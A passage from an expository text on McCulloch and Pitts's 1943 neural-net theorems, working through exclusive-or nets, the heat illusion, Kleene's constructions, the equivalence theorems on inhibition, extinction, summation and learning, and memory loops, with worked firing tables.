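Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. No single McCulloch-Pitts neuron can compute it. Each input has to fire the cell when it is active alone, so neither can inhibit it. But then both inputs together excite the cell at least as much as either one alone, so it also fires when both are active and it should be silent.

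The 1943 paper has no diagram for exclusive-or, but the blocks produce one directly from the formula "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)". It takes three neurons besides the inputs:

- Neuron A fires for "x₁ and not x₂". It receives two excitatory synapses from x₁ and an inhibitory one from x₂.
- Neuron B fires for "x₂ and not x₁", with the connections the other way round.
- Neuron C fires for "A or B", and receives two excitatory synapses from each.

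All three have h = 2. Suppose the inputs arrive at step 0, when the rest of the net is silent, and no more inputs arrive after that.

| x₁ at step 0 | x₂ at step 0 | A at step 1 | B at step 1 | C at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, each input blocks the neuron that the other excites, so nothing reaches C. This happens only when both inputs arrive at the same step. If x₁ fires at step 0 and x₂ at step 1, C fires at steps 2 and 3, once for each input.

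With two neurons instead of three, the inhibition arrives one step too late. Let D fire for "x₁ and x₂", and let E, which should compute "x₁ or x₂, but not both", receive excitation directly from both inputs and inhibition from D. When both inputs fire at step 0, E wrongly fires at step 1 because D was still silent at step 0. Adding an "or" neuron between the inputs and E delays the excitation by one step and corrects the error, but this brings the count back to three.

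The repaired net, "(x₁ or x₂) and not (x₁ and x₂)", does the same thing as the original but has different connections. McCulloch and Pitts noted that an unlimited number of nets can carry out any given expression. Knowing what a net does is therefore not enough to work out how it is wired.

### Why there is no plain "not"

People who specify a condition may want to use "not", "implies" or "if and only if" as well as the four operations. Theorem III provides a test for such conditions, as long as they refer to a fixed number of steps back. A net without loops can represent the condition by firing if, and only if, the condition is false when none of the neurons in the condition fires at any of the times it mentions.

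A condition that fails the test has no net because each of the four operations produces a false statement from false ones, and so does any combination of them. In Kleene's words, neural firing "can only be propagated but not originated". Once the inputs to a loop-free net have been silent for long enough, every neuron in it is silent. A "not" neuron would have to fire then, so such a net cannot contain one.

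To show that every condition that passes the test does have a net, McCulloch and Pitts relied on a standard fact of logic: any such condition is equivalent to a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which requires some neurons to fire and others to be silent. Take the condition "x₃, and x₁ if and only if x₂". It contains an "if and only if", but it is false when all three neurons are silent, so it passes. It has two alternatives:

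(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₃ and not x₁ and not x₂)

The second contains two negations, but it can be rewritten as "x₃ and not (x₁ or x₂)", which uses only the permitted operations. This rewriting works whenever an alternative requires at least one neuron to fire. It fails for an alternative made up entirely of negations, because there is no term to put before the "and not". Such an alternative would also make the whole condition true when no neuron fires.

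Without x₃, the same condition fails the test, because x₁ and x₂ also agree when both are silent. The input x₃ supplies the excitation that the net cannot produce by itself.

Introductions to the subject often state that networks of McCulloch-Pitts neurons can compute all logical functions. For nets without loops that signal an answer by firing, this is true of exactly half of them. As von Neumann noted, n inputs have 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions, since there are 2ⁿ input patterns and a function may be true or false for each. Theorem III fixes the answer for one pattern, complete silence, and that halves the number. With two inputs, eight of the sixteen functions remain:

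- never
- x₁
- x₂
- x₁ and x₂
- x₁ or x₂
- x₁ and not x₂
- x₂ and not x₁
- exclusive-or

A single neuron can compute seven of these, all except exclusive-or. McCulloch later wrote in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that a neuron can compute all but two of the sixteen. That count is correct for a linear threshold unit, which can fire without any input if its threshold is low enough, but not for the neuron of 1943.

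He also summarised the 1943 paper there as proof that a net can carry out any operation on information that can be specified finitely and unambiguously. But a loop-free net that starts from rest and has no other input cannot meet the finite, unambiguous specification "fire one step after every step at which the input was silent".

Permanently active lines make this restriction easy to get around. Von Neumann allowed such lines and called them "live". If the excitatory input of an "and-not" block is live, the block fires whenever its inhibitory input is silent, so it computes "not". His theorem that three basic components suffice for every function depends on live lines. The 1943 assumptions don't rule out an input neuron that fires at every step, but something outside the net has to drive it.

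Kleene instead let a neuron's silence represent a formula. A delay neuron attached to x is silent exactly when x was silent one step before, so its silence represents "not x". Silence cannot excite the next neuron, but an inhibitory synapse lets that neuron fire only when the first is silent. Kleene tracked whether each neuron's firing or its silence represented the formula and chose the next connection accordingly.

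Von Neumann found a clever way around this problem that needs no inhibition. He represents each statement by a pair of lines, exactly one of which is active at any time. The upper line is active when the statement is true, and the lower line when it is false. Swapping the two lines negates the statement. To form "a and b", an "and" neuron combines the upper lines and an "or" neuron combines the lower ones, since "a and b" is false if either part is. Half of the input lines are always active, so the net never has to produce activity out of silence.

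With ordinary single lines, a net made only of "and" and "or" blocks could not do this. Switching on another input can never switch such a net's output off, as "x₁ and not x₂" requires. The net can compute only the first five of the eight functions in the list, and the other three need inhibition.

### The heat illusion

McCulloch and Pitts demonstrated their method with an example about sensation in the skin. If a cold object touches the skin only for a moment, they wrote, the person feels heat. If it stays longer, the person feels only cold, with no warmth first.

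They gave the heat receptor the number 1 and the cold receptor the number 2. Activity in neuron 3 means a sensation of heat, and activity in neuron 4 a sensation of cold. For simplicity, they assumed that cold has to last two steps before the person feels it as cold. The requirements are:

N₃(t) if and only if N₁(t − 1), or [N₂(t − 3) and not N₂(t − 2)]

N₄(t) if and only if N₂(t − 2) and N₂(t − 1)

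Both formulas are false if nothing fires, so they pass the test of Theorem III. The construction begins with the innermost part of the formulas and works outwards:

1. A delay block runs from neuron 2 to a new neuron *a*, which therefore repeats the cold signal one step later.
2. An "and" block runs from *a* and 2 to neuron 4. It fires if the cold receptor was active at two successive steps.
3. An "and-not" block runs from *a* and 2 to a new neuron *b*, with the inhibition coming from 2. It fires if the cold receptor was active and then stopped.
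4. An "or" block runs from 1 and *b* to neuron 3.

The whole net has two input neurons and four others. When the cold receptor fires at step 0 only, its activity is as follows.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (cold receptor) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (feels cold) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (feels heat) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

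Neuron 4 never fires, because *a* and the cold receptor are never active together. Neuron 3 fires at step 3, and the person feels heat, which matches the description.

Now suppose that the cold receptor fires at four steps in a row.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (cold receptor) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
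| *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (feels cold) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (feels heat) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sensation of cold begins at step 2 with no warmth before it, which again agrees with the description. But neuron 3 fires at step 6, signalling warmth after the cold has gone. The verbal description does not mention this warmth and seems to exclude it with the words "only of cold".

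The cause is the formula "N₂(t − 3) and not N₂(t − 2)", which is true whenever a cold stimulus ends, no matter how long it lasted. Piccinini likewise describes neuron 3 as responding to brief activity of the cold receptor. McCulloch and Pitts evidently wanted this, but their formula also makes the neuron respond when longer activity ends.

Adding one inhibitory synapse from neuron 4 to *b* would correct the net. In the second table, neuron 4 is active at step 4, so *b* could not fire at step 5 and the late warmth would disappear. The brief stimulus would still produce heat, because neuron 4 stays silent throughout. The fault lies in the formula, which does not match what its author had in mind, and the theorems guarantee only that the net matches the formula.

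McCulloch and Pitts wanted to make a point about knowledge, that whether a sensation corresponds to the outside world depends on the wiring in between. In this net, the neuron for heat fires although only cold has touched the skin. Judging the net as physiology would be unfair. With a synaptic delay of about half a millisecond, a touch of one millisecond would count as long. McCulloch and Pitts added that other assumptions about the receptors would lead to other nets with the same illusion.

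### Kleene's two-step construction

The 1943 proofs are hard to read, partly because of Carnap's notation. In 1951 Kleene used tables of zeros and ones to restate the results about loop-free nets more precisely.

An "event", in his terms, is any property of the input. He began with events that concern a fixed number of recent time steps. If there are k input neurons and the event covers ℓ steps, a table with kℓ entries records the whole input over those steps. Two input neurons over three steps give six entries, and so 2⁶ = 64 possible tables. Choosing which of the 64 count as occurrences defines an event, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible events, or about 18 billion billion. An event is "positive" if it occurs only when at least one input neuron fires during those steps. Half of the events are positive.

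Kleene proved that for every positive event of this kind, there is a net with a neuron that fires two steps after the end of the period if and only if the event has occurred. He credited the theorem to McCulloch and Pitts, except for the two-step limit, which he added.

The net has three parts. Chains of delay neurons carry the earlier inputs forward, so the whole table is present in the net at once. The second part has one detector neuron for each table that counts as an occurrence. Every 1 in the table becomes an excitatory synapse on the detector and every 0 an inhibitory one, and the threshold equals the number of 1s, so the detector responds to that table alone. Finally, an "or" neuron fires if any detector has fired. The detectors and the "or" neuron each account for one of the two steps.

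In one of his examples, the event occurs for only two tables. In the first, only input 2 fires at the first step, both inputs fire at the second, and only input 1 fires at the third. In the second table, input 1 fires at all three steps and input 2 never fires. The detectors for these tables need thresholds of 4 and 3, respectively. Besides the inputs, the net has these two detectors, four delay neurons and the final "or" neuron, seven in all.

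The restriction to positive events is necessary because a detector for the table with no 1s would have a threshold of zero. Fewer than two steps would not be enough for every positive event, since exclusive-or is a positive event that covers a single step and no single neuron can detect it.

The construction gives nets that respond quickly but can use far more detectors than necessary. In Kleene's example, with two inputs over three steps, the event occurs if input 2 fired one step ago, or if it fired two steps ago and is silent now. Input 1 does not matter. The first alternative fixes one of the six entries and so covers 32 tables, and the second fixes two and covers 16. Since 8 tables belong to both, the event covers 32 + 16 − 8 = 40 tables, and each needs its own detector.

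The short description gives a much smaller net, which needs two delay neurons for input 2, one neuron for each alternative and a final "or" neuron.

Kleene showed that an intermediate version of the net can be built from the tables that do *not* count, of which there are 24 here. One neuron fires if anything has fired, 23 others each detect one of these tables, and the last neuron fires if the first is active and none of the 23 inhibits it.

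| Method | Delay neurons | Neurons in the middle layer | Last neuron | Total besides inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detector for every table that counts | 4 | 40 | 1 | 45 |
| A neuron for every table that does not count | 4 | 24 | 1 | 29 |
| Built from the short description | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The difference in the number of connections is even greater. With single synapses throughout, the net with 45 neurons has 284 connections and the net with five has seven. All three nets produce their output after two steps. Even the smallest has one more neuron than it needs, because the second delay neuron already performs the function of the neuron for the first alternative.

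Choosing the shorter of the two lists helps only to a limited extent. Ten inputs over three steps have more than a billion possible tables, and if half of them count, either list requires over 500 million neurons. Kleene's theorem proves that a net exists, but it gives little indication of whether the net would be small enough for a brain or a machine.

A designer can often save neurons by giving up speed. Kleene proved that a formula with several nested layers of "and" and "or" can become a net with the same number of layers, each taking one time step. He also considered neurons that would need an unrealistic number of synapses. A neuron with a million excitatory synapses can be replaced by a net in which no neuron has more than a hundred, and the output comes only two steps later. If the original neuron was an "or", the replacement takes 10,000 neurons in its first layer, 100 in its second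 and one in its third.

Kleene also proved the converse, that in a net without loops the firing of any neuron other than an input is equivalent to some positive event over a fixed number of steps. That number is the number of synapses on the longest path to the neuron. In the heat net, the longest path to neuron 3 runs from 2 through *a* and *b* and crosses three synapses, so nothing that happened more than three steps earlier can affect whether neuron 3 fires. At half a millisecond per synapse, a loop-free net would need a chain of about 120,000 neurons to retain a single impulse for one minute.

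## Proofs about the assumptions: absolute inhibition and fixed connections

The constructions for nets without loops depend on the five assumptions, and McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons might not satisfy all of them. They therefore added four theorems, IV to VII, to cover cases where inhibition only raises the threshold, the threshold rises after a neuron has fired, impulses add up over time, or new synapses form. According to these theorems, fixed nets of the original neurons can do the same things as nets with these other properties, "save for time".

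### The choice of absolute inhibition

McCulloch and Pitts considered two ways an inhibitory synapse might work. It might produce a substance that raises the neuron's threshold, or it might lie where its electrical disturbance opposes the excitation arriving nearby. They preferred the second because experiments with electrical stimulation had already shown such effects of position, so it required no new hypothesis. But either mechanism could produce a complete or partial block, so this preference gave them no reason to choose absolute inhibition.

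In the 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts admitted that connections change, but on inhibition they wrote only that experiment had not decided whether it was absolute. Piccinini overstates this in writing that they admitted absolute inhibition was false of the nervous system. About twenty years later, in *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise*, McCulloch gave "simplicity" as the reason for assuming absolute inhibition, and added that physiologists had since found that inhibitory effects add up, as excitatory ones do.

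Absolute inhibition makes the formulas simpler. Under absolute inhibition, a neuron fires if it receives enough excitation and no inhibition, however many inhibitory neurons there are. Under relative inhibition, the excitation needed depends on which inhibitory neurons are active. Four inhibitory neurons have 16 possible combinations of activity, and the formula may need a separate case for each.

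### Narrow and extended equivalence

To argue that the choice made no difference, McCulloch and Pitts had to define what it means for two nets to do the same thing, and they used two standards. Let P be a condition on the inputs, such as "neurons 1 and 2 both fired one step ago". A net realizes P in the narrow sense if one of its neurons fires at step t exactly when P is true at t. It realizes P in the extended sense if one of its neurons fires at step t + n exactly when P was true at t, where the delay n can be long but must be the same for every input.

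Two rules for neurons are equivalent in the extended sense if nets that follow either rule can realize every condition that nets following the other can. The nets may differ in wiring and in number of neurons.

McCulloch and Pitts stated their theorems in the extended sense because theorems about exact timing would have depended on the assumptions made about the neuron, and nobody knew at the time which assumption was right. They considered the looser standard sufficient wherever the exact time that impulses take to pass through the net is "not crucial". At the end of the paper, they suggested that the difference between the two standards shows why experiments on timing are useful. If two nets give the same results at different speeds, an experimenter can tell which one is present only by measuring the speed.

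### Replacing relative inhibition with a veto

In Theorem IV, McCulloch and Pitts state that relative and absolute inhibition are equivalent in the extended sense. They let each active inhibitory synapse raise the threshold by one. This loses no generality because a neuron can make several such synapses.

Their example has one inhibitory input, x₁, and two excitatory inputs, x₂ and x₃. With single synapses and h = 1, the neuron fires under relative inhibition when

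x₂ + x₃ − x₁ ≥ 1

If x₁ is silent, either excitatory input is enough. If x₁ is active, the threshold is 2 and the neuron needs both.

No single neuron with absolute inhibition can do this, because a veto from x₁ would also silence it when all three inputs are active. Three neurons can do it:

- Neuron A receives one excitatory synapse from x₂ and one from x₃, has h = 1, and receives an inhibitory synapse from x₁.
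- Neuron B receives the same excitatory synapses, has h = 2, and receives no inhibition.
- Neuron C has h = 1 and fires if A or B has fired.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | One neuron, relative inhibition (step 1) | A (step 1) | B (step 1) | C (step 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
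| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C always gives the same output as the single neuron, but one step later. This delay is unavoidable because a net that produces its output after one step has only one neuron between the inputs and the output, and no single neuron with absolute inhibition can match the required output. The two kinds of inhibition are therefore not equivalent in the narrow sense.

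Rojas gives the same circuit for any threshold m. One unit has threshold m and is open to the veto, a second has threshold m + 1 and is not, and a third fires if either of them does. When the inhibitory input is silent, the first unit applies the correct threshold, and the second never fires without it. When the inhibitory input is active, the first unit is silent and the second applies the raised threshold. (The textbook describes relative inhibition as lowering the firing threshold, but this must be a slip, since the circuit raises it.)

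With two inhibitory inputs that make one synapse each, the first layer needs four neurons. The first has threshold h, and either input can veto it. The second and third have threshold h + 1. Only the first input can veto the second neuron, and only the second input can veto the third. The fourth has threshold h + 2 and no inhibition. This method needs a neuron for every set of inhibitory inputs, so ten such inputs may require 1,024 neurons and a final "or" neuron to replace a single cell.

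McCulloch and Pitts remarked, without going through this construction, that the firing rule for relative inhibition can be written as a formula using only the four operations that their nets can carry out. By Theorem II, there is then a net for that formula. The formula is false when every input is silent, because the threshold is positive.

The delay does not have to accumulate in a large net. The firing of a neuron in a loop-free net with relative inhibition is a positive event in Kleene's sense, and Kleene proved that a net with absolute inhibition can signal any such event two steps after it ends. The original net needs at least one step, so the replacement net is at most one step slower, though it may be enormous.

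### Turning a veto into a negative weight

The reverse replacement takes no extra time or neurons. McCulloch and Pitts wrote only that each inhibitory neuron should make a "sufficiently large number" of inhibitory synapses on the cell. Rojas's formula for the smallest sufficient number follows from the firing rule.

Suppose the neuron has threshold h and receives E excitatory synapses in all, so that its excitation can never exceed E. If an inhibitory neuron makes r synapses on it, then under relative inhibition its activity raises the threshold to h + r. To prevent firing in every case, the new threshold has to be greater than E:

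h + r ≥ E + 1, and so r ≥ E − h + 1

Each inhibitory neuron needs this many synapses because it must be able to block the cell alone. If E is less than h, the cell never fires and needs no inhibition.

For example, a neuron with h = 2 and two synapses from each of two excitatory neurons has E = 4, so r = 3.

The rule for a McCulloch-Pitts neuron can therefore be written as a single weighted sum. With synapse counts n₁ to nₖ for the excitatory neurons, and r = E − h + 1, the neuron fires when

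n₁x₁ + … + nₖxₖ − r(y₁ + … + yₘ) ≥ h

This is where the negative weights of the textbook version can come from. They are a translation of the 1943 rule, and they all have the same value, which depends on how many excitatory synapses the cell has. If a third excitatory neuron adds two synapses to the neuron in the example, E becomes 6. Three inhibitory synapses are no longer enough, because six active excitatory synapses exceed the raised threshold of 5, so the weight has to change from −3 to −5. Absolute inhibition works however many excitatory synapses there are. Without it, every inhibitory neuron would need 981 synapses to have the same effect on a cell with 1,000 excitatory synapses and a threshold of 20.

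### What the veto costs a single neuron

A neuron with relative inhibition can copy any neuron with absolute inhibition, but the reverse is not true, so a single neuron can compute fewer functions when inhibition is absolute. The lost functions can be counted by treating two neurons as the same if they respond identically to every input pattern, whatever their synapses, and by requiring the threshold to be positive.

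Under absolute inhibition, each input that affects the neuron either excites it or, on its own, prevents it from firing. The function the neuron computes therefore depends only on which inputs are excitatory, which combinations of them are enough to fire it, and which of the remaining inputs are inhibitory rather than without effect.

With one excitatory input there is one possible requirement, that it be active. With two there are two, "either" and "both". (If only one of the two mattered, the neuron would belong with those that have one excitatory input.) With three there are nine:

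- at least one input, at least two, or all three (3 functions)
- a particular input together with at least one of the others (3 functions)
- a particular input, or else both of the others (3 functions)

For three inputs, the total is as follows.

| Excitatory inputs | Ways to choose them | Possible requirements | Roles for the remaining inputs | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | – | 1 (never fires) |
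| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| | | | **Total** | **34** |

The same calculation for two inputs gives 1 + 2 × 1 × 2 + 2 = 7.

Relative inhibition adds the functions in which excitation can overcome an inhibitory input. No such functions exist for two inputs. If one input excites and the other inhibits, the inhibition either stops the neuron or changes nothing, because no further excitation is available. A neuron with two inputs can therefore compute 7 functions under either rule.

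Three inputs make outvoting possible. Suppose that a and b excite the neuron and y inhibits it. Activity in y raises the threshold, which can only shorten the list of patterns that fire the cell. If it leaves none, y has a veto, and if it leaves the list unchanged, y has no effect. The 34 functions already include both cases. Five others remain:

| Fires when y is silent for | Fires when y is active for | Rule |
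|---|---|---|
| a or b | a | 2a + b − y ≥ 1 |
| a or b | b | a + 2b − y ≥ 1 |
| a or b | a and b | a + b − y ≥ 1 |
| a | a and b | 2a + b − y ≥ 2 |
| b | a and b | a + 2b − y ≥ 2 |

The third row is the example from the 1943 paper. Any of the three inputs can be the inhibitory one, which gives 15 new functions. One more possibility has a single excitatory input a and two inhibitory inputs y and z. The neuron fires when a is active unless y and z are both active, which is the rule 2a − y − z ≥ 1. Three choices of a give three functions, so the total under relative inhibition is 34 + 15 + 3 = 52.

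Of the 256 functions of three inputs, 128 are false when all the inputs are silent. Loop-free nets can compute exactly these 128 with either kind of inhibition. A single neuron can compute 34 of them if inhibition is absolute and 52 if it only raises the threshold. The remaining 76 need a net in either case. Absolute inhibition cannot raise the threshold of a single cell, but a net can produce the same effect with two cells that receive the same excitatory inputs and have different thresholds. The inhibitory input vetoes the cell with the lower threshold, so only the other can fire.

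### Thresholds that rise after firing

The second assumption includes the idealisation that a neuron's threshold does not depend on whether it has just fired. McCulloch and Pitts called a temporary loss of responsiveness after activity "extinction". They described it with whole numbers b₁, b₂, b₃, where the threshold is b₁ above normal one step after the neuron fires, b₂ above normal after two steps, and so on until it returns to normal. They argued that rounding to whole numbers loses nothing because synapses also come in whole numbers.

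Suppose a neuron has h = 2, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1, with every later b equal to 0. If it receives constant excitation from step 0 on, it fires as follows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with 2 active synapses | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fires? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold with 3 active synapses | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Fires? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

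Stronger excitation makes the neuron fire more often, which is the kind of variation that Rashevsky's group had studied.

According to Theorem V, extinction is equivalent to absolute inhibition. The proof begins by using relative inhibition to make an ordinary neuron inhibit itself. In the example, the neuron makes two inhibitory synapses on itself, which take effect one step after it fires. It also excites a relay neuron, whose one inhibitory synapse on it takes effect after two steps. In general, each delay j has its own loop, which contains j neurons, counting the original, and ends in bⱼ inhibitory synapses. If a neuron fires again before recovering, the effects add up, which agrees with the remark in the 1943 introduction that frequent activity makes the loss of excitability worse.

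The construction as stated only raises thresholds. The same introduction mentions that a recovering neuron is sometimes more excitable than normal. To imitate this, the loop for that delay would have to end in excitatory synapses, with fewer than h of them so that the neuron did not make itself fire.

McCulloch and Pitts then appealed to Theorem IV, by which absolute inhibition can replace relative inhibition. Since relative self-inhibition can replace extinction, they concluded that absolute inhibition can too. This argument is slightly hasty, because the replacement in Theorem IV may add a time step, and an extra step inside a loop changes what the loop does.

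The difficulty already appears in the three-neuron circuit. Let x₁ be the neuron's own previous firing, so that its threshold rises from 1 to 2 for one step after it fires. With x₂ constantly active and x₃ silent, this neuron should fire at every second step. In the obvious replacement, the output neuron C inhibits A, but this inhibition arrives one step late, so C repeatedly fires for two steps and then stays silent for two. Having A and B both inhibit A directly fixes this, because C fires one step after either of them does. C then fires at every second step. The theorem is correct, but substituting one circuit for another is not always enough to prove it.

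The reverse replacement uses an explanation of inhibition that physiologists had relied on before they found direct inhibitory synapses. Suppose a neuron needs two signals from the same source to fire, one arriving directly and the other through an intermediate cell. If a second source has just fired the intermediate cell, that cell is unresponsive, so the direct signal arrives alone and has no effect, and the second source has inhibited the neuron without an inhibitory synapse. In the paper's version, the neuron fires if the exciting cell fired two steps earlier and the inhibiting cell did not fire three steps earlier, so the inhibition must start one step before the excitation.

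### Impulses that add up over time

Theorem VI, which McCulloch and Pitts called "well-known", states that spatial summation, the adding up of impulses that arrive together at different synapses, can replace both temporal summation and facilitation. Temporal summation is the adding up of impulses that arrive at different times, and facilitation occurs when earlier activity makes a later stimulus more effective. Experimenters had observed temporal summation over intervals much longer than a quarter of a millisecond, the longest interval over which the 1943 neuron can combine impulses, and facilitation raises the same problem for the model.

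The method delays the earlier impulses until the later ones arrive. In the paper's example, a neuron fires if its input was active at two successive steps. The input makes one synapse on the neuron directly and another through a delay neuron, and h = 2. If the input fires at steps 0 and 1, the delay neuron also fires at step 1, the two signals arrive together, and the neuron fires at step 2. A single input impulse produces two signals that arrive one step apart, and neither can fire the neuron alone.

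More delay neurons and different synapse counts can imitate an effect that fades. For example, an impulse could act through three synapses at first, two a step later and one a step after that. With h = 4, the neuron fires when there is an impulse now and at least one in the two previous steps. Older impulses have no effect because the chain of delay neurons has ended.

McCulloch and Pitts used this result to interpret experiments. If two weak stimuli in succession cause a response that neither causes alone, the reason may be a lasting change in a single neuron or a set of paths with different delays. Summation in a large group of neurons is therefore not evidence of summation in individual neurons.

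### Fixed wiring that imitates learning

To allow for learning under the fifth assumption, McCulloch and Pitts described what they considered the simplest permanent change in a net. Some of an axon's endings cannot excite the next neuron at first. If that neuron ever fires while these endings are active, they become ordinary synapses and can excite it from then on. Theorem VII states that loops can replace such alterable synapses.

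In their example, neuron 3 always responds to neuron 2, and comes to respond to neuron 1 as well once neurons 1 and 2 have fired together:

N₃(t) if and only if N₂(t − 1), or [N₁(t − 1) and, at some step up to t − 1, neurons 1 and 2 both fired]

This resembles a conditioned reflex. Neuron 2 might respond to food, neuron 1 to a bell, and neuron 3 might cause salivation.

A net with one extra neuron, L, satisfies the formula. Both L and neuron 3 have h = 2.

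- L receives one synapse from neuron 1, one from neuron 2 and two from itself. It starts to fire when 1 and 2 are active together, and after that it keeps itself firing.
- Neuron 3 receives two synapses from neuron 2, one from neuron 1 and one from L. It fires for neuron 2 alone, or for neuron 1 and L together.

Suppose that the bell rings alone at step 0, together with the food at step 2, and alone again at steps 4 and 7.

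| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bell) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (food) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (response) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first bell has no effect because L is silent. The food causes the response at step 3, and the bell and food together start L. The bell alone then causes a response at steps 5 and 8, and the only difference from the first bell is that L is now active. No synapse has changed, although someone who could observe only neurons 1, 2 and 3 might conclude that the synapse from 1 to 3 had become stronger.

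This small net works partly because neuron 3 has no other inputs. Once L is firing, it activates one synapse on neuron 3 at every step, so any unrelated neuron with a single synapse on neuron 3 could also make it fire. A larger net would need an "and" neuron that passes on the signal from neuron 1 only while L is active, and delays to keep the other signals in time with it.

The same method can imitate more gradual learning. A second loop might start only if the bell and the food coincide while the first loop is active, and a third only after the second. Each active loop could open one more synapse, so the response to the bell would grow stronger with each of three pairings. Rojas claims more generally that networks with loops can imitate weights and thresholds that vary over time. This holds for weights with a limited number of values, since a fixed net has only a limited number of loops.

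However, the designer has to provide for every possible change in advance, deciding which coincidences will matter and what their effects will be. If each of 1,000 neurons might form a connection to any of the others, there are 999,000 possible connections, and each needs its own recording neuron, even if the connection never forms. The net also has no general method for improving its behaviour, such as the later rules for adjusting weights.

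Loops are also a fragile kind of memory, because if L fails to fire at a single step, the record is lost and the net behaves as though the bell and the food had never coincided. Such a memory is hard to reconcile with learning that survives coma, and McCulloch and Pitts did not offer the loops as an explanation of real learning. Nor did they offer the other nets as explanations of extinction and facilitation, which they attributed to continuous electrical and chemical changes. The equivalence mattered to them because, if a fixed net can imitate every net that learns in this way, learning does not affect their conclusion that the relations between neural events are those of propositional logic.

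Kleene accepted the equivalences as one of the paper's results. Physiologists could not determine which model was most nearly correct, and he thought it implausible that any fitted exactly, but the alternatives could produce only the same behaviour. That conclusion covers only the alternatives McCulloch and Pitts considered, all of which assume a common clock and perfectly reliable neurons.

Theorem VII also does not cover every change in a net's connections. At the end of the paper, McCulloch and Pitts wrote that altering a net damages the relation between a person's ideas and the facts, and they listed hallucinations, delusions and confusion among the results. This seems to conflict with Theorem VII, which treats learning as an alteration of the net. The two can be reconciled if the theorem applies only to changes that follow a known rule, which a larger fixed net can include from the start.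 An injury that cuts connections at random follows no such rule and leaves a different net.

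## Proofs about loops: memory, finite automata and the Turing machine

In a net without loops, an impulse can affect a neuron for only as many steps as there are synapses on the longest path to it. A single neuron with a synapse on itself removes this limit.

### A neuron that stores one fact

Suppose neuron M has a threshold of h = 1 and receives one excitatory synapse from an input neuron x and one from itself. M is silent at the start, and x fires at steps 2 and 5.

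| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the first impulse from x, M excites itself at every step and never stops. Its firing rule is

M(t) if and only if x(t − 1) or M(t − 1)

Repeated substitution only leads further back in time, as in McCulloch's early attempts to describe loops. McCulloch and Pitts therefore used the logician's "there is" to state that M fires at t if and only if there is an earlier step at which x fired.

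M stores only one fact about the past. From step 3 on, its activity would be the same if x had fired only once, or at every step. McCulloch and Pitts concluded more generally that a net's present state is an incomplete record of its past, because the activity of all the neurons at one step, together with the input, fixes their activity at the next step but not at the step before. They even told psychiatrists that "for prognosis, history is never necessary", because anything in a patient's past that can still make a difference must show up in the present state of the net. That is correct if the state is known, but a psychiatrist does not know the state of a patient's neurons, and the history may be the best evidence about it.

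With a threshold of 2 and the same two synapses, M fires only if both x and M fired one step earlier. If M fires at step 0, it keeps firing as long as x fires at every step. If x does not fire at step 3, M stops firing at step 4 and never fires again, even if x does. At this threshold, M represents "x has fired at every step so far".

This second version works only if M is firing at the start, and Kleene proved that no other wiring avoids the problem when x is the only input. If every other neuron starts silent and x does not fire at the first step, the whole net is still silent one step later, so its later activity cannot depend on whether that step has passed. Kleene's remedy was to add an input neuron that fires once to start the net.

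He illustrated the danger with imaginary robots for the "Tuvian Navy". Each robot was to abandon ship if it had smelled no rat for three hours and then saw land. The builders installed the robots in harbour and switched them on, and three moments later every robot went overboard. A net that had just started, with all its neurons silent, was in the same state as one that had gone three hours without smelling a rat.

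### A ring that keeps time

Now let neurons A, B and C form a ring. A has one synapse on B, B has one on C, and C has one on A, all with h = 1. If only A fires at step 0, one impulse travels round the ring.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
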